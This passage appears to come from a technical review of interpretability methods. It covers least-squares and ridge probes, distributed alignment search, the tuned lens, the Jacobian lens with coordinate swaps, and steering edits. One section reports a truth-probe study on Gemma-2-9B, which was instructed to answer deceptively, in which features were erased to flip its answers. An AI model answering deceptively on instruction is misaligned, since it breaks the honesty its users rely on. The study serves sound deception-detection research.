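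### Probes that read quiet directions

A trained predictor can also go wrong because of the way researchers fit it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared ordinary least squares with *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. They analyzed the weights along the principal components of the hidden states, where each weight can be found separately. With n samples and a penalty of strength λ, the weight along one component is

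weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Ordinary least squares has λ = 0. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically the product of their standard deviations divided by √n. If the component hardly varies, dividing this covariance by its variance gives a large weight.

For example, take 8,000 samples and a target with variance 1. A component with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target typically gets a least-squares weight of about 1.1, while a useful component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets 0.25. Each weight is the component's covariance with the target divided by its variance, and a penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to that variance. This reduces the useful weight by about a quarter, to 0.19, and the spurious weight by a factor of about 12,500.

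To find out which directions the model uses, the researchers needed a reference that doesn't depend on a probe. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that also appeared in the dispute over patching. For a single direction, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random unit vector v.
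2. Run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and replace the base state's component along v with the source's.
3. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the one that the source's value should produce.
4. Adjust v by gradient descent to reduce the difference, and repeat over many pairs of prompts.

The model's weights stay fixed. DAS never checks whether v predicts the target, only whether exchanging components along v has the right effect.

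The first test used a small transformer trained on a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves among three hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The researchers could compute the correct belief and the correct output for any belief, so they could use a probe to shift the model's belief and compare the resulting output with the exact answer. They fitted the probes on every sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise.

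The second test used Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". Probes predicted the person's birth year from the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of the name. The researchers intervened by replacing one person's component along a direction with another's, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. They chose the ridge penalty that gave the best results under this intervention.

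| Task and method | Error when predicting | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Markov model, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Markov model, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year, least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Birth year, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
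| Birth year, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(For the Markov model, each method finds a plane rather than a single direction, and the angle is the larger of the two between planes.)

In both tasks, the least-squares direction gives the best predictions but works worst for steering the model. On Llama, intervening along it leaves an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. DAS shows the opposite pattern. A readout along the DAS direction explains only 31% of the variation in birth year, but exchanging the component along that direction has the largest useful effect.

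Testing on new data exposes part of the problem. On a held-out fifth of the Llama prompts, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge error hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. But on held-out Markov sequences, least squares still predicted about ten times better than ridge even though steering with it had no effect, so held-out accuracy can't replace an intervention.

The Markov result is somewhat extreme. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, and a variance that small is probably little more than rounding error. A fitting routine that discards nearly constant components would avoid at least that part of the failure. The Llama result doesn't have this problem. In that experiment, DAS also searched the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights for a combination with an effect that no single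 component had, and found none.

The least-squares direction may not be inert under a much larger push. An exchange along a direction moves the state only as far as the component naturally varies, and on Llama a typical exchange along the ridge direction moves the state about 13 times as far as one along the least-squares direction. Exchanges of natural size are still the right test of what the model uses in normal operation, because a direction's influence depends on how much the state varies along it as well as how sensitive the model is to it.

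Ridge's direction on Llama puts little weight on the first principal component, whose variance is about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction, so ridge did not succeed merely by choosing whatever varies most. The steering is only partly successful, though. The typical error in the predicted decade (after taking square roots) falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS.

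Regularization can also introduce a mismatch. In the earlier example, a and b correlate at 0.8 and the model uses only b. If the hidden state contains both, least squares assigns a weight of 0 to a and 1 to b. Ridge with λ/n = 1 assigns 0.24 to a and 0.40 to b, and as the penalty grows, the weight on a approaches 80% of the weight on b. The penalty suppresses low-variance directions and spreads weight across correlated, high-variance ones. This may be one reason performance under intervention worsened again when the penalty became too large. Emneby and colleagues say that ridge is not guaranteed to find the directions a model uses, and they recommend choosing the penalty by intervention.

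*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* restricts the probe, during training, to between 8 and 128 directions that have large effects on later computation. These probes steered the model much better than ordinary ones, especially in early and middle layers, and detected concepts almost as well. Ordinary probes evidently put some weight on directions that have little effect on later computation, and those directions can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

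### A truth probe split into features

*Decodability is Not Causality* tests which parts of a probe are responsible for its effect on behavior. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively, and the model replied "True" or "False". A published truth probe, applied at layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

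The sparse autoencoder in this study has 16,384 features, each with a direction d and an activation that measures how strongly the feature is present. *Decodability is Not Causality* ranks these features in two ways. The first ranking uses the alignment between d and the probe's weight vector. The second uses how much a small change in the feature's activation would change the model's preference for "True" over "False", measured by the average size of the gradient.

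The rankings have little in common. They share 12 of their top 100 features, and their rank correlation over all features is 0.10. The overlap is still far greater than chance, since two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average.

The researchers then erased groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Erasing 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and erasing 54 flipped 27%. Erasing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and erasing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't reflect a general breakdown.

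The contrast is smaller in the stricter checks. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The 27% figure also depends on the number of shared features. The rate peaks at 31% with 96 and falls to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones push the answer in the opposite direction.

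A comparison of other groups, all with 16 features, helps to explain the mismatch:

| Features erased | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features in the first group were chosen for how active they are as well as how well they align with the probe. Only 3 of the 16 are among the 16 best aligned, yet the group affects the answers nearly three times as much as the best-aligned 16 do. So the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses, but the features that contribute most to the probe's readings are a fairly good one. The gradient ranking, like the alignment ranking, ignores how active a feature is. A feature can have a large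 gradient but rarely be active, and erasing it then changes nothing.

Almost all the flips went from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one sample of 800 statements). The erasure removed evidence for "True" rather than making the model honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, one layer and one kind of question.

In the appendix, a logistic regression probe for the same task classified between 98% and 100% of its training examples correctly whatever the regularization penalty. But the features the probe appeared to read depended heavily on the penalty. Of the 30 features weighted most heavily without a penalty, a mild penalty kept 23, a stronger one kept 18, and the strongest kept only 4.

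### From concept probes to lenses

Sampling noise, which affected the least-squares probes, is probably a smaller problem for a tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on about 65 million tokens. By the formula for spurious weights, that many independent samples would make those weights about 90 times smaller than 8,000 samples would. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the real reduction is smaller, but it should still be large.

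The short training run helps too. Plain gradient descent learns slowly along directions that hardly vary. If it covers 10% of the remaining distance per step along a direction with variance 1, then after 250 steps it has covered only 0.25% of the distance along a direction with variance 0.0001. A tuned lens therefore stays close to its starting point, the logit lens, along the directions that vary least. Its loss also differs from squared error, so the formulas for linear probes apply to it only approximately.

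As the truth-probe result suggests, a large entry in a lens's matrix doesn't show that the lens relies on the corresponding direction, because the hidden state may barely vary along it. Causal basis extraction avoids this mistake because it works with real hidden states.

Omitted-variable bias applies in full here, since neither more data nor a shorter training run removes it. It should be worst in early layers, far below layer 18, the layer used in the Pythia ablation test, because most of the model's attention layers come later and more of the final prediction depends on other token positions.

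The OCA lens of Li and Janson largely avoids this bias. Training can't give it a weight of 0.8 on a, because none of its trained constants multiply the hidden state. In the example it would predict a constant and explain none of the variance. It still predicts better than the tuned lens on GPT-2-XL, which suggests that any benefit the tuned lens got there from correlations with other positions was smaller than the benefit of the nonlinear computation it lacked.

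## The Jacobian lens and its causal comparison with the tuned lens

A tuned lens gets its weights from training, so they can include correlations with no causal role. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, has no training loss and takes its weights from the model's derivatives. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they compared it with the logit lens and the tuned lens on the company's Claude models. They measured how well each lens reads the model's intermediate steps and how editing the hidden state along each lens's directions affects the model's answer.

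### Averaging the model's derivatives

Suppose we slightly change one coordinate of the hidden state at layer l and token position t, then run the remaining layers. The final hidden state shifts at position t and at later positions, which receive information from t through attention. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of these responses. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in final coordinate i per unit change in intermediate coordinate j.

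The responses differ from one text to the next, so the J-lens uses their average:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

The average runs over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text with 128 tokens each. The lens puts this one matrix in place of all the later layers and then applies the model's own last step:

JLens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

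Here W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalization. If J were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

The average is meant to separate the model's general tendency to output a word when its hidden state changes in a certain way from the effects of that change that are specific to one text. A single text's Jacobian mixes the two. Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that includes effects on later words is therefore more likely to connect that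 part of the hidden state with "basketball" than a lens that covers only the next word.

The released code differs slightly from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the code sums the derivatives over later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each text because their hidden states are atypical. If the formula's average weights every pair of positions equally, the sum is a constant multiple of that average for texts of equal length. The final normalization removes the constant, so summing instead of averaging doesn't change the readings.

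Every lens of this form assigns a direction to each token. Before normalization, the score of a token with unembedding vector w is w · (J h), which equals (Jᵀw) · h. We call Jᵀw the token's *lens vector*. In the tuned lens, whose matrix is A, the lens vector is Aᵀw, and in the logit lens it is w itself. We can therefore run the same experiment on all three lenses, using each one's vector for a word such as "Mars".

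### Exchanging one concept for another

The main experiment is the *coordinate swap*. It takes the lens vectors of two words, a source s and a target t, and places them side by side in a matrix V. It then finds the amounts c of the two vectors that together make up the hidden state's component in their plane, and exchanges those amounts:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V( swap(c) − c )

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the correct amounts when the two vectors overlap. Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

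For example, let the source vector be (1, 0, 0), the target vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state (2.3, 0.4, 5). This state consists of 2 units of the source, 0.5 units of the target, and 5 units along the third axis. After the swap it has 0.5 units of the source and 2 of the target, with the third coordinate unchanged, so the new state is (1.7, 1.6, 5).

An experimenter can also double the strength of the swap. At the ordinary strength, the edit is only as large as the difference between the amounts of the two words in the hidden state, so it does almost nothing when those amounts are about equal.

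### How the tuned lens skips to the answer

To answer "red" to one of the Anthropic prompts, the model must first identify the planet Mars. The J-lens's top word is "color" in the early-middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" (layers are numbered from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears in its list at some layers, but never as the top word.

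Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's objective "correlational rather than causal" and say that the lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. They suggest that the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, then shows the most likely word of that kind at every layer. On a prompt containing a protein sequence, it shows the next letter of the sequence, and on a poem it shows white space.

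The training loss explains this behavior. Suppose the model finally gives "red" 90%, while a lens at a middle layer gives "Mars" 60% and "red" 30% and matches the model on the remaining 10%. This lens may describe the middle layer very well, but its loss is 1.43 bits, whereas a lens that gives "red" 90% at that layer would have no loss. Training therefore pushes intermediate concepts out of the lens's top ranks whenever the hidden state allows a guess at the final answer.

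Nanda distinguishes the two methods by what they estimate. Regression estimates what the final layer will contain, given that the model is now processing basketball, so it includes everything that later layers usually compute from there. The Jacobian estimates what the model would be more likely to output if the basketball component grew by a tiny amount. A change that small hardly alters which later computations take place.

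However, "skipping ahead" only describes which words the lens displays. It doesn't show that the tuned lens depends on parts of the hidden state that the model ignores. A lens could detect Mars using the same direction as the model and display "red" because Mars leads to "red" on this prompt. The researchers had to intervene to find out whether the lens and the model use different directions.

### Three lenses on the same prompts

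The researchers assembled six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions, word associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept, which is a single token and appears in neither the prompt nor the output. They applied each lens at one chosen position and counted the concept as recovered if it appeared among the top k words at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into a score that is 1 when the concept always ranks first.

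The causal comparison used two measures. The first was the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after an ablation that set the hidden state's component along the concept's lens vector to zero. The second was whether swapping the concept for another changed the model's top answer to the one that the new concept implies.

| Measure | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
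| Recovery of intermediate concepts | Between the other two | Lowest, with almost nothing on association and poetry | Highest on all six sets |
| Effect of ablation, multi-step questions | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens | Largest |
| Swap success | Lower | Lower | Substantially higher on all three models |
| Agreement with the model's next-token prediction | Better than the J-lens at most layers | Best at every layer | Worst at most layers |

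The lenses rank in the opposite order in the bottom row from the other rows. The lens that best predicts the model's output has less useful directions for the model's intermediate steps, so a low prediction loss is a poor reason to choose a lens for studying those steps.

Some of the recovery results reflect the design of the test more than the lenses' directions. In the association and poetry sets, the chosen position comes just before a period or a line break. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, so it shows punctuation there, as expected.

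The ablation result is better evidence, but it relies on zero ablation, which can make a direction look important regardless of what it represents. The doubled KL divergence might therefore partly reflect where the J-lens's vectors lie in the distribution of hidden states. The paper is also inconsistent about where the ablation is applied. The text describes ablation at the position where the lens is read, but a figure caption describes ablation at all positions (except in the poetry set), which would remove more information.

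The swap is the most demanding of these measures because general damage to the model would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new concept. A direction has to carry the right content to succeed. The J-lens led on this measure in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's small, medium and large models of that generation.

### What else differs between the J-lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens is trained and covers only the next token, while the J-lens is computed from derivatives and also includes effects on later tokens. Either difference could explain the better vectors.

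The researchers tried several versions of the J-lens, including one restricted to the current position, and found them fairly similar overall. Nanda interprets the same results somewhat differently, saying that the single-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's lead comes from later tokens. He adds that the researchers themselves report better readings in earlier layers even with a single-position J-lens, an improvement that would hardly show up in scores based on the best layer.

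The tuned lens's lack of access to later tokens can't fully explain its poor results, because the logit lens has no access to them either and recovered concepts better. Training the tuned lens to match the model's output somehow made it worse at recovering concepts. A cleaner test would be to train a tuned lens on the model's average output over later positions. If its swaps then worked as well as the J-lens's, what a lens predicts would matter more than whether it is built from derivatives or by training.

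The J-lens isn't very sensitive to how it is made. Ten text samples were enough for it to beat both alternatives, and using 1,000 improved it modestly. Holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives sometimes increased the effect of ablation.

### The tuned lens in the early layers

None of the lenses gives meaningful readings in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, but comparing them there shows where the tuned lens's advantage in prediction comes from.

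From layer 0 to layer 33, the tuned lens's vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. Their readings nevertheless differ a great deal. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's bias vector b, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell to nearly zero. In these layers, the trained matrix A is therefore close to the identity, and the tuned lens amounts to

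Unembed( LayerNorm(h + b) )

The result shows that, at these depths, the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from a constant that is the same for every text. The researchers conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input there. That is slightly too strong, because h is still in the formula and the readings can change with it.

The simplest explanation for a matrix close to the identity in the early layers is that those layers contain little that a linear map could use to predict the output. But training may also not have moved the matrix very far. If the Anthropic researchers started their translators at the identity, as Belrose and colleagues did, longer training might have produced translators that could read something in those layers.

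Given this finding, good causal scores for a tuned lens in the first third of a model would need careful checking. The finding does not undermine the ablation test on Pythia 410M, which used a layer three quarters of the way up.

The J-lens's vectors are also unusual in these layers, where they lie in a small subspace and are nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. Between layers 38 and 58, their similarity to the logit lens's vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7, and in this range the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack this kind of content or hold it in a form that an average derivative over so many layers can't capture.

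### Changing a fact halfway through a question

The clearest demonstration of a swap uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appears in the J-lens's readings at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

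They repeated this with 50 such two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap put the right new answer first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Chance would account for very few of these successes, because the answer has to be a specific word. The 16-point gap between Haiku and the larger models is less certain, since a difference of that size could easily arise by chance with 50 questions.

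Swaps can also change a plan. Given the opening line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so it did more than replace the last word.

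### Does a causal definition guarantee the result?

An obvious objection is that the J-lens was perhaps bound to do better on a test of effects on the model's output, because its vectors are, by construction, directions that affect that output on average.

The objection partly holds for ablation. The averaged Jacobian gives large weight to directions with large effects on the final hidden state, and erasing such a direction should usually change the output more. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns small changes averaged over ordinary text, whereas the test erases a whole component on unusual prompts. Still, the doubled KL divergence is about what one would expect from the definition alone.

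By definition, increasing the "ant" component makes the model more likely to output the word "ant". But the definition doesn't guarantee that swapping in "ant" will make the model more likely to output "6" when the question is about legs. For that to happen, later layers must take the "ant" component as input and look up a fact about it.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" might work only because the vector for "ant" overlaps with the vector for "6" and so inserts the answer directly. The researchers tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts ("spider" and "ant") or the answers ("8" and "6") over different ranges of layers. If the vectors did overlap in this way, both kinds of swap should start working at the same depth. Instead, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. This is consistent with the model computing the answer from the concept,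 since the hidden state would contain no "8" to exchange until the model had computed it.

Nanda considered a subtler version of the same worry. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might never identify France as a separate step. It could instead add a general "French" direction to a "capital city" direction, giving a sum that points towards "Paris". He thinks this unlikely, because swapping the country and swapping the capital should then work about equally well, and in Anthropic's results the country swaps were significantly more effective in the middle layers. When his team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, both swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at. The advantage of country swaps in the middle layers is therefore a tendency across prompts, and a single successful swap can't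 establish that the model took two steps.

An arithmetic example more directly rules out the possibility that the inserted vector already contains the answer. Sonnet 4.5 answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, after computing the intermediate values 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model favored 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it favored 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both replacements put the same vector for 63 into the hidden state, so if that vector had contained a ready-made answer, the model would have favored the same answer each time. The later layers must have performed different operations on the vector depending on which number it replaced.

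The same argument works for facts. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activations on prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. The same edit produced a different answer to each question, which pushing the model directly towards one output word could not do.

### Splitting a probe that owes nothing to the lens

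Successful swaps show that the J-lens's vectors carry usable content, but not whether other directions would work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can express and the part it can't.

1. For a concept such as China, they collected prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it.
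2. They averaged the hidden states over these prompts and subtracted the average for all concepts. The result is an ordinary probe direction.
3. They approximated the probe with a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, using only positive amounts. This is the probe's J-lens part, and it typically accounts for 10 to 15% of the probe's variance.
4. They ran the swap separately with the J-lens part and with the remainder.

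| What the researchers swapped, on 90 two-step questions | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder makes up most of the probe but has less than half the effect. With 90 questions, the sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap. A probe built from averages seems to consist largely of information that correlates with a concept but does little to determine the answer. This agrees with the earlier studies of truth and birth-year probes, in which directions that predicted equally well had very different effects.

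The last row reports a test of how the remainder has any effect. Later layers might use the altered remainder to work out the new concept, then write it into the J-lens directions. Holding the coordinates along those directions at their original values blocks this route, and the success rate drops from 28% to 6%. The researchers conclude that even the remainder works through the J-lens directions.

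The experiment also allows a different reading, because it leaves the original concept in the J-lens coordinates at full strength. The hidden state therefore contains China in one part and France in another. The result shows that the remainder rarely overrides an intact signal for the original concept, but the remainder could still have a weaker route of its own to the output, which the conflicting signal outweighs.

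A related experiment separated the two parts more clearly. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it, and they swapped in another item. They made all the edits the same size, so neither part had the advantage of a larger edit. The new item reached the model's top five words in 88% of trials with pure J-lens vectors, in 59% with the J-lens part of a separately built concept vector, and in 5% with the remainder. This test is very close to the lens's definition, since the model only has to output the word itself. The two-step questions are more convincing because the word and the answer differ.

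### Which directions survive the averaging

A derivative at one point describes one hidden state in one text. It isn't obvious that an average over thousands of them should describe anything. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models and found that the average can look quite unlike any of its members. In their theory, what the average retains depends on the size of a direction's effect and on its consistency across positions and texts. The exact formula for the strength of a direction v is

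length of J v = a × ρ_position × ρ_context

- a is the average length of the model's response, over all texts and positions.
- ρ_position is the share of that length that remains after averaging each text's responses over later positions.
- ρ_context is the share that remains after then averaging over texts.

Both shares lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the response is a single number, and we measure it at two later positions in each of two texts:

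| Direction | Responses in text 1 | Responses in text 2 | a | ρ_position | ρ_context | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong, alternates between positions | 6, −6 | 6, −6 | 6 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Strong, reverses between texts | 6, 6 | −6, −6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong, partly reverses | 6, 6 | −2, −2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The weak but steady direction ends up as strong as the direction in the last row, even though the latter's typical effect is twice as large. The two middle directions vanish, although the model responds to them three times as strongly as to the steady one.

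The J-lens should favor content whose effects stay roughly constant from one token to the next, such as the topic of a document, over content whose effects change quickly, such as the type of word. Both examples come from Ostrow and colleagues, who also describe a family of modified lenses that weight later positions with a wave of a chosen frequency, and so pick out effects that alternate.

A word's lens vector is usually a mixture of several such directions. Each direction contributes according to its strength in the averaged matrix and how well its effect on the final hidden state lines up with the word's unembedding vector. So a word's vector is clean only to the extent that the model has a steady direction whose effects match that word.

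This theory suggests that the J-lens will mostly err by omission. A direction that is strong in the averaged matrix affects the model in most contexts, but a direction missing from the matrix can still matter a great deal if its effect depends on the context. In Ostrow and colleagues' example, a model that has just read "today is opposite day" has to process many features differently, and an average over ordinary text can't capture that change. The first of the two requirements from 2023 allows such omissions.

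Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a later variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which is meant to reduce the cancellation. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. These weights are chosen using labeled tasks so that the lens displays the correct intermediate step. This makes it partly a trained lens again, so its ability to recover intermediate steps is no longer independent evidence that its directions are the ones the model uses.

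### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only show concepts that a single token expresses. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and in a scenario about blackmail the lens shows the fragment "black". A reader has to recognize which pieces belong together, and a multi-token concept has no single vector to swap.

This may explain some of the failed swaps. In the larger version of the France experiment, with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word's vector was only weakly present before the swap.

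Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small integers in some other way, or its internal representation of "three" may not line up with the vector for the token "three". The causal test can't distinguish these, because a swap can fail either when the model doesn't use the concept or when the lens has the wrong direction for it.

To get vectors for longer names, the researchers used a template lens, the extension described earlier that works from the average hidden state just before a word. They built it for about 12,700 words, using passages that Claude wrote to lead up to each one. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these vectors changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". As names grew from one to four tokens, the J-lens's success at both reading and swapping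 dropped sharply, while the template lens's stayed about the same.

The template lens uses no derivatives and, like the tuned lens, is correlational and sometimes shows the answer too early. Yet for single-token concepts, its swaps worked about as well as the J-lens's, modestly better on one set of questions and modestly worse on another. So a correlational method can find directions that the model uses, and being correlational can't fully explain why the tuned lens's vectors do so poorly in swaps. The template lens fits each word separately, on passages chosen for that word, while the tuned lens fits all words at once with a single matrix that minimizes the error in the next token.

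### Two tests that ask about different directions

In 2023, the tuned lens did well in causal tests by Belrose and colleagues. For layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most influenced the lens's output also influenced the model's. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's vectors did poorly in swaps on Claude. The tests concern different directions, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Belrose and colleagues searched for directions that change the lens's whole output, whichever words that affects, while Gurnee and colleagues used the vector of a single word, on prompts where the model doesn't output that word.

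A small example shows how a lens can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates:

- c is 1 when the text asks for a color.
- m is 1 when the model has identified Mars.
- s is 1 when the next word will be "Mars".

All three are otherwise 0. A tuned lens, trained on next words, might give "red" a score of 2c + 2m, "blue" a score of 2c, and "Mars" a score of 2s. On a question about the color of Mars, c and m are 1 and s is 0. If these three words are the whole vocabulary, the lens gives "red" a probability of 87% and "blue" 12%.

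If we set m to zero, the lens gives "red" and "blue" 47% each. If the model uses m to predict "red", its own prediction of "red" will weaken in much the same way. The coordinate m is then important to both lens and model in the same way, which is enough to meet the 2023 requirements. But the lens's vector for "Mars" lies along s, which is already zero on this prompt, so erasing that vector changes nothing, and neither does swapping it with another planet's equally inactive vector.

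The J-lens would include m in its vector for "Mars", because a model that has identified Mars is more likely to output the word at some later position, so its swap would work. In this example, both lenses detect a coordinate that the model uses, but the tuned lens associates it with the next word and the J-lens associates it with the concept itself.

The example shows that the two results are compatible, but not that this is what happens in Claude or in Pythia. The experiments also differ in other ways, any of which could have contributed to the different results. Pythia 410M is far smaller than Claude and may do far less multi-step reasoning. The 2023 test used ordinary text and replaced components with their averages, while the 2026 test used questions designed to require an intermediate step and set components to zero.

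To settle the matter, researchers would need to run both tests on both lenses in the same model. Causal basis extraction would need a small change for the J-lens. Because the J-lens doesn't try to predict the next token, the shift in its output should be compared with the shift in the model's outputs over all later positions. If the tuned lens's top directions passed the causal basis extraction test in a model where its word vectors still failed in swaps, the explanation above would be right. If its top directions failed too, the good result on Pythia would probably not extend to larger models.

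## Editing the model along lens directions

If a lens vector stands for a feature that the model uses, changing the hidden state along that vector should change the model's behavior accordingly. Increasing the "coffee" component, for example, should make the model write coherent text about coffee. Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" was one such test. These tests are appealing because their results are visible in the model's answers, but a successful edit is weaker evidence than it looks, and a failed one is hard to interpret.

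### What a successful edit can hide

The simplest edit is a *push*, which adds a multiple of a word's vector to the hidden state. A push can work even if the model never computes with that vector, because the residual stream carries the addition straight to the unembedding. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) expresses this as an approximation. If C stands for the final normalization and unembedding, and d is the added vector, then

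C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The effect then depends only on how the unembedding maps d to logits. The approximation leaves out the later layers' response, which would show whether the model uses the feature.

A large edit can dominate the output by size alone. Suppose a hidden state has 2,560 coordinates, and we add a word's unembedding vector that is perpendicular to the state and scaled to the same length. Half of the new state's squared length then lies along that vector, compared with about 1/2,560 along a typical random direction. The word will probably rank first unless the later layers' contributions outweigh the edit.

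Many different vectors can also produce the same behavior. Some directions hardly affect the output, so adding one of them to a steering vector that works gives another that works. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that success measured only by behavior cannot support claims about internal representations.

Comparing an edit with the plain unembedding vector helps rule out the possibility that the edit works only by directly promoting an output word. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for edits that change which of 15 software tools a model calls. The edits add the average difference between two tools' hidden states. If they worked only by promoting the tool's name, adding the name's unembedding vector at the same size should work equally well. The average difference worked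 better over a band of layers further from the output, while the unembedding vector worked better near the output.

### What a failed edit leaves open

As with Anthropic's failed swaps of number words, a failed edit doesn't show whether the problem is the model, the lens, or the experimenter's choice of layer, token position or strength. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that in some language models with image encoders attached, J-lens vectors could read the image content, but pushing along them didn't change the answer at any strength. The paper calls such edits "convergent rather than conclusive evidence for the lens".

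Edits can also work where a lens can't read the answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, had expected edits to fail where the logit lens couldn't find the answer. The edits used *function vectors*, which are average differences between hidden states on prompts with worked examples and on prompts without them. Adding one can make a model perform a task without any examples, such as giving antonyms.

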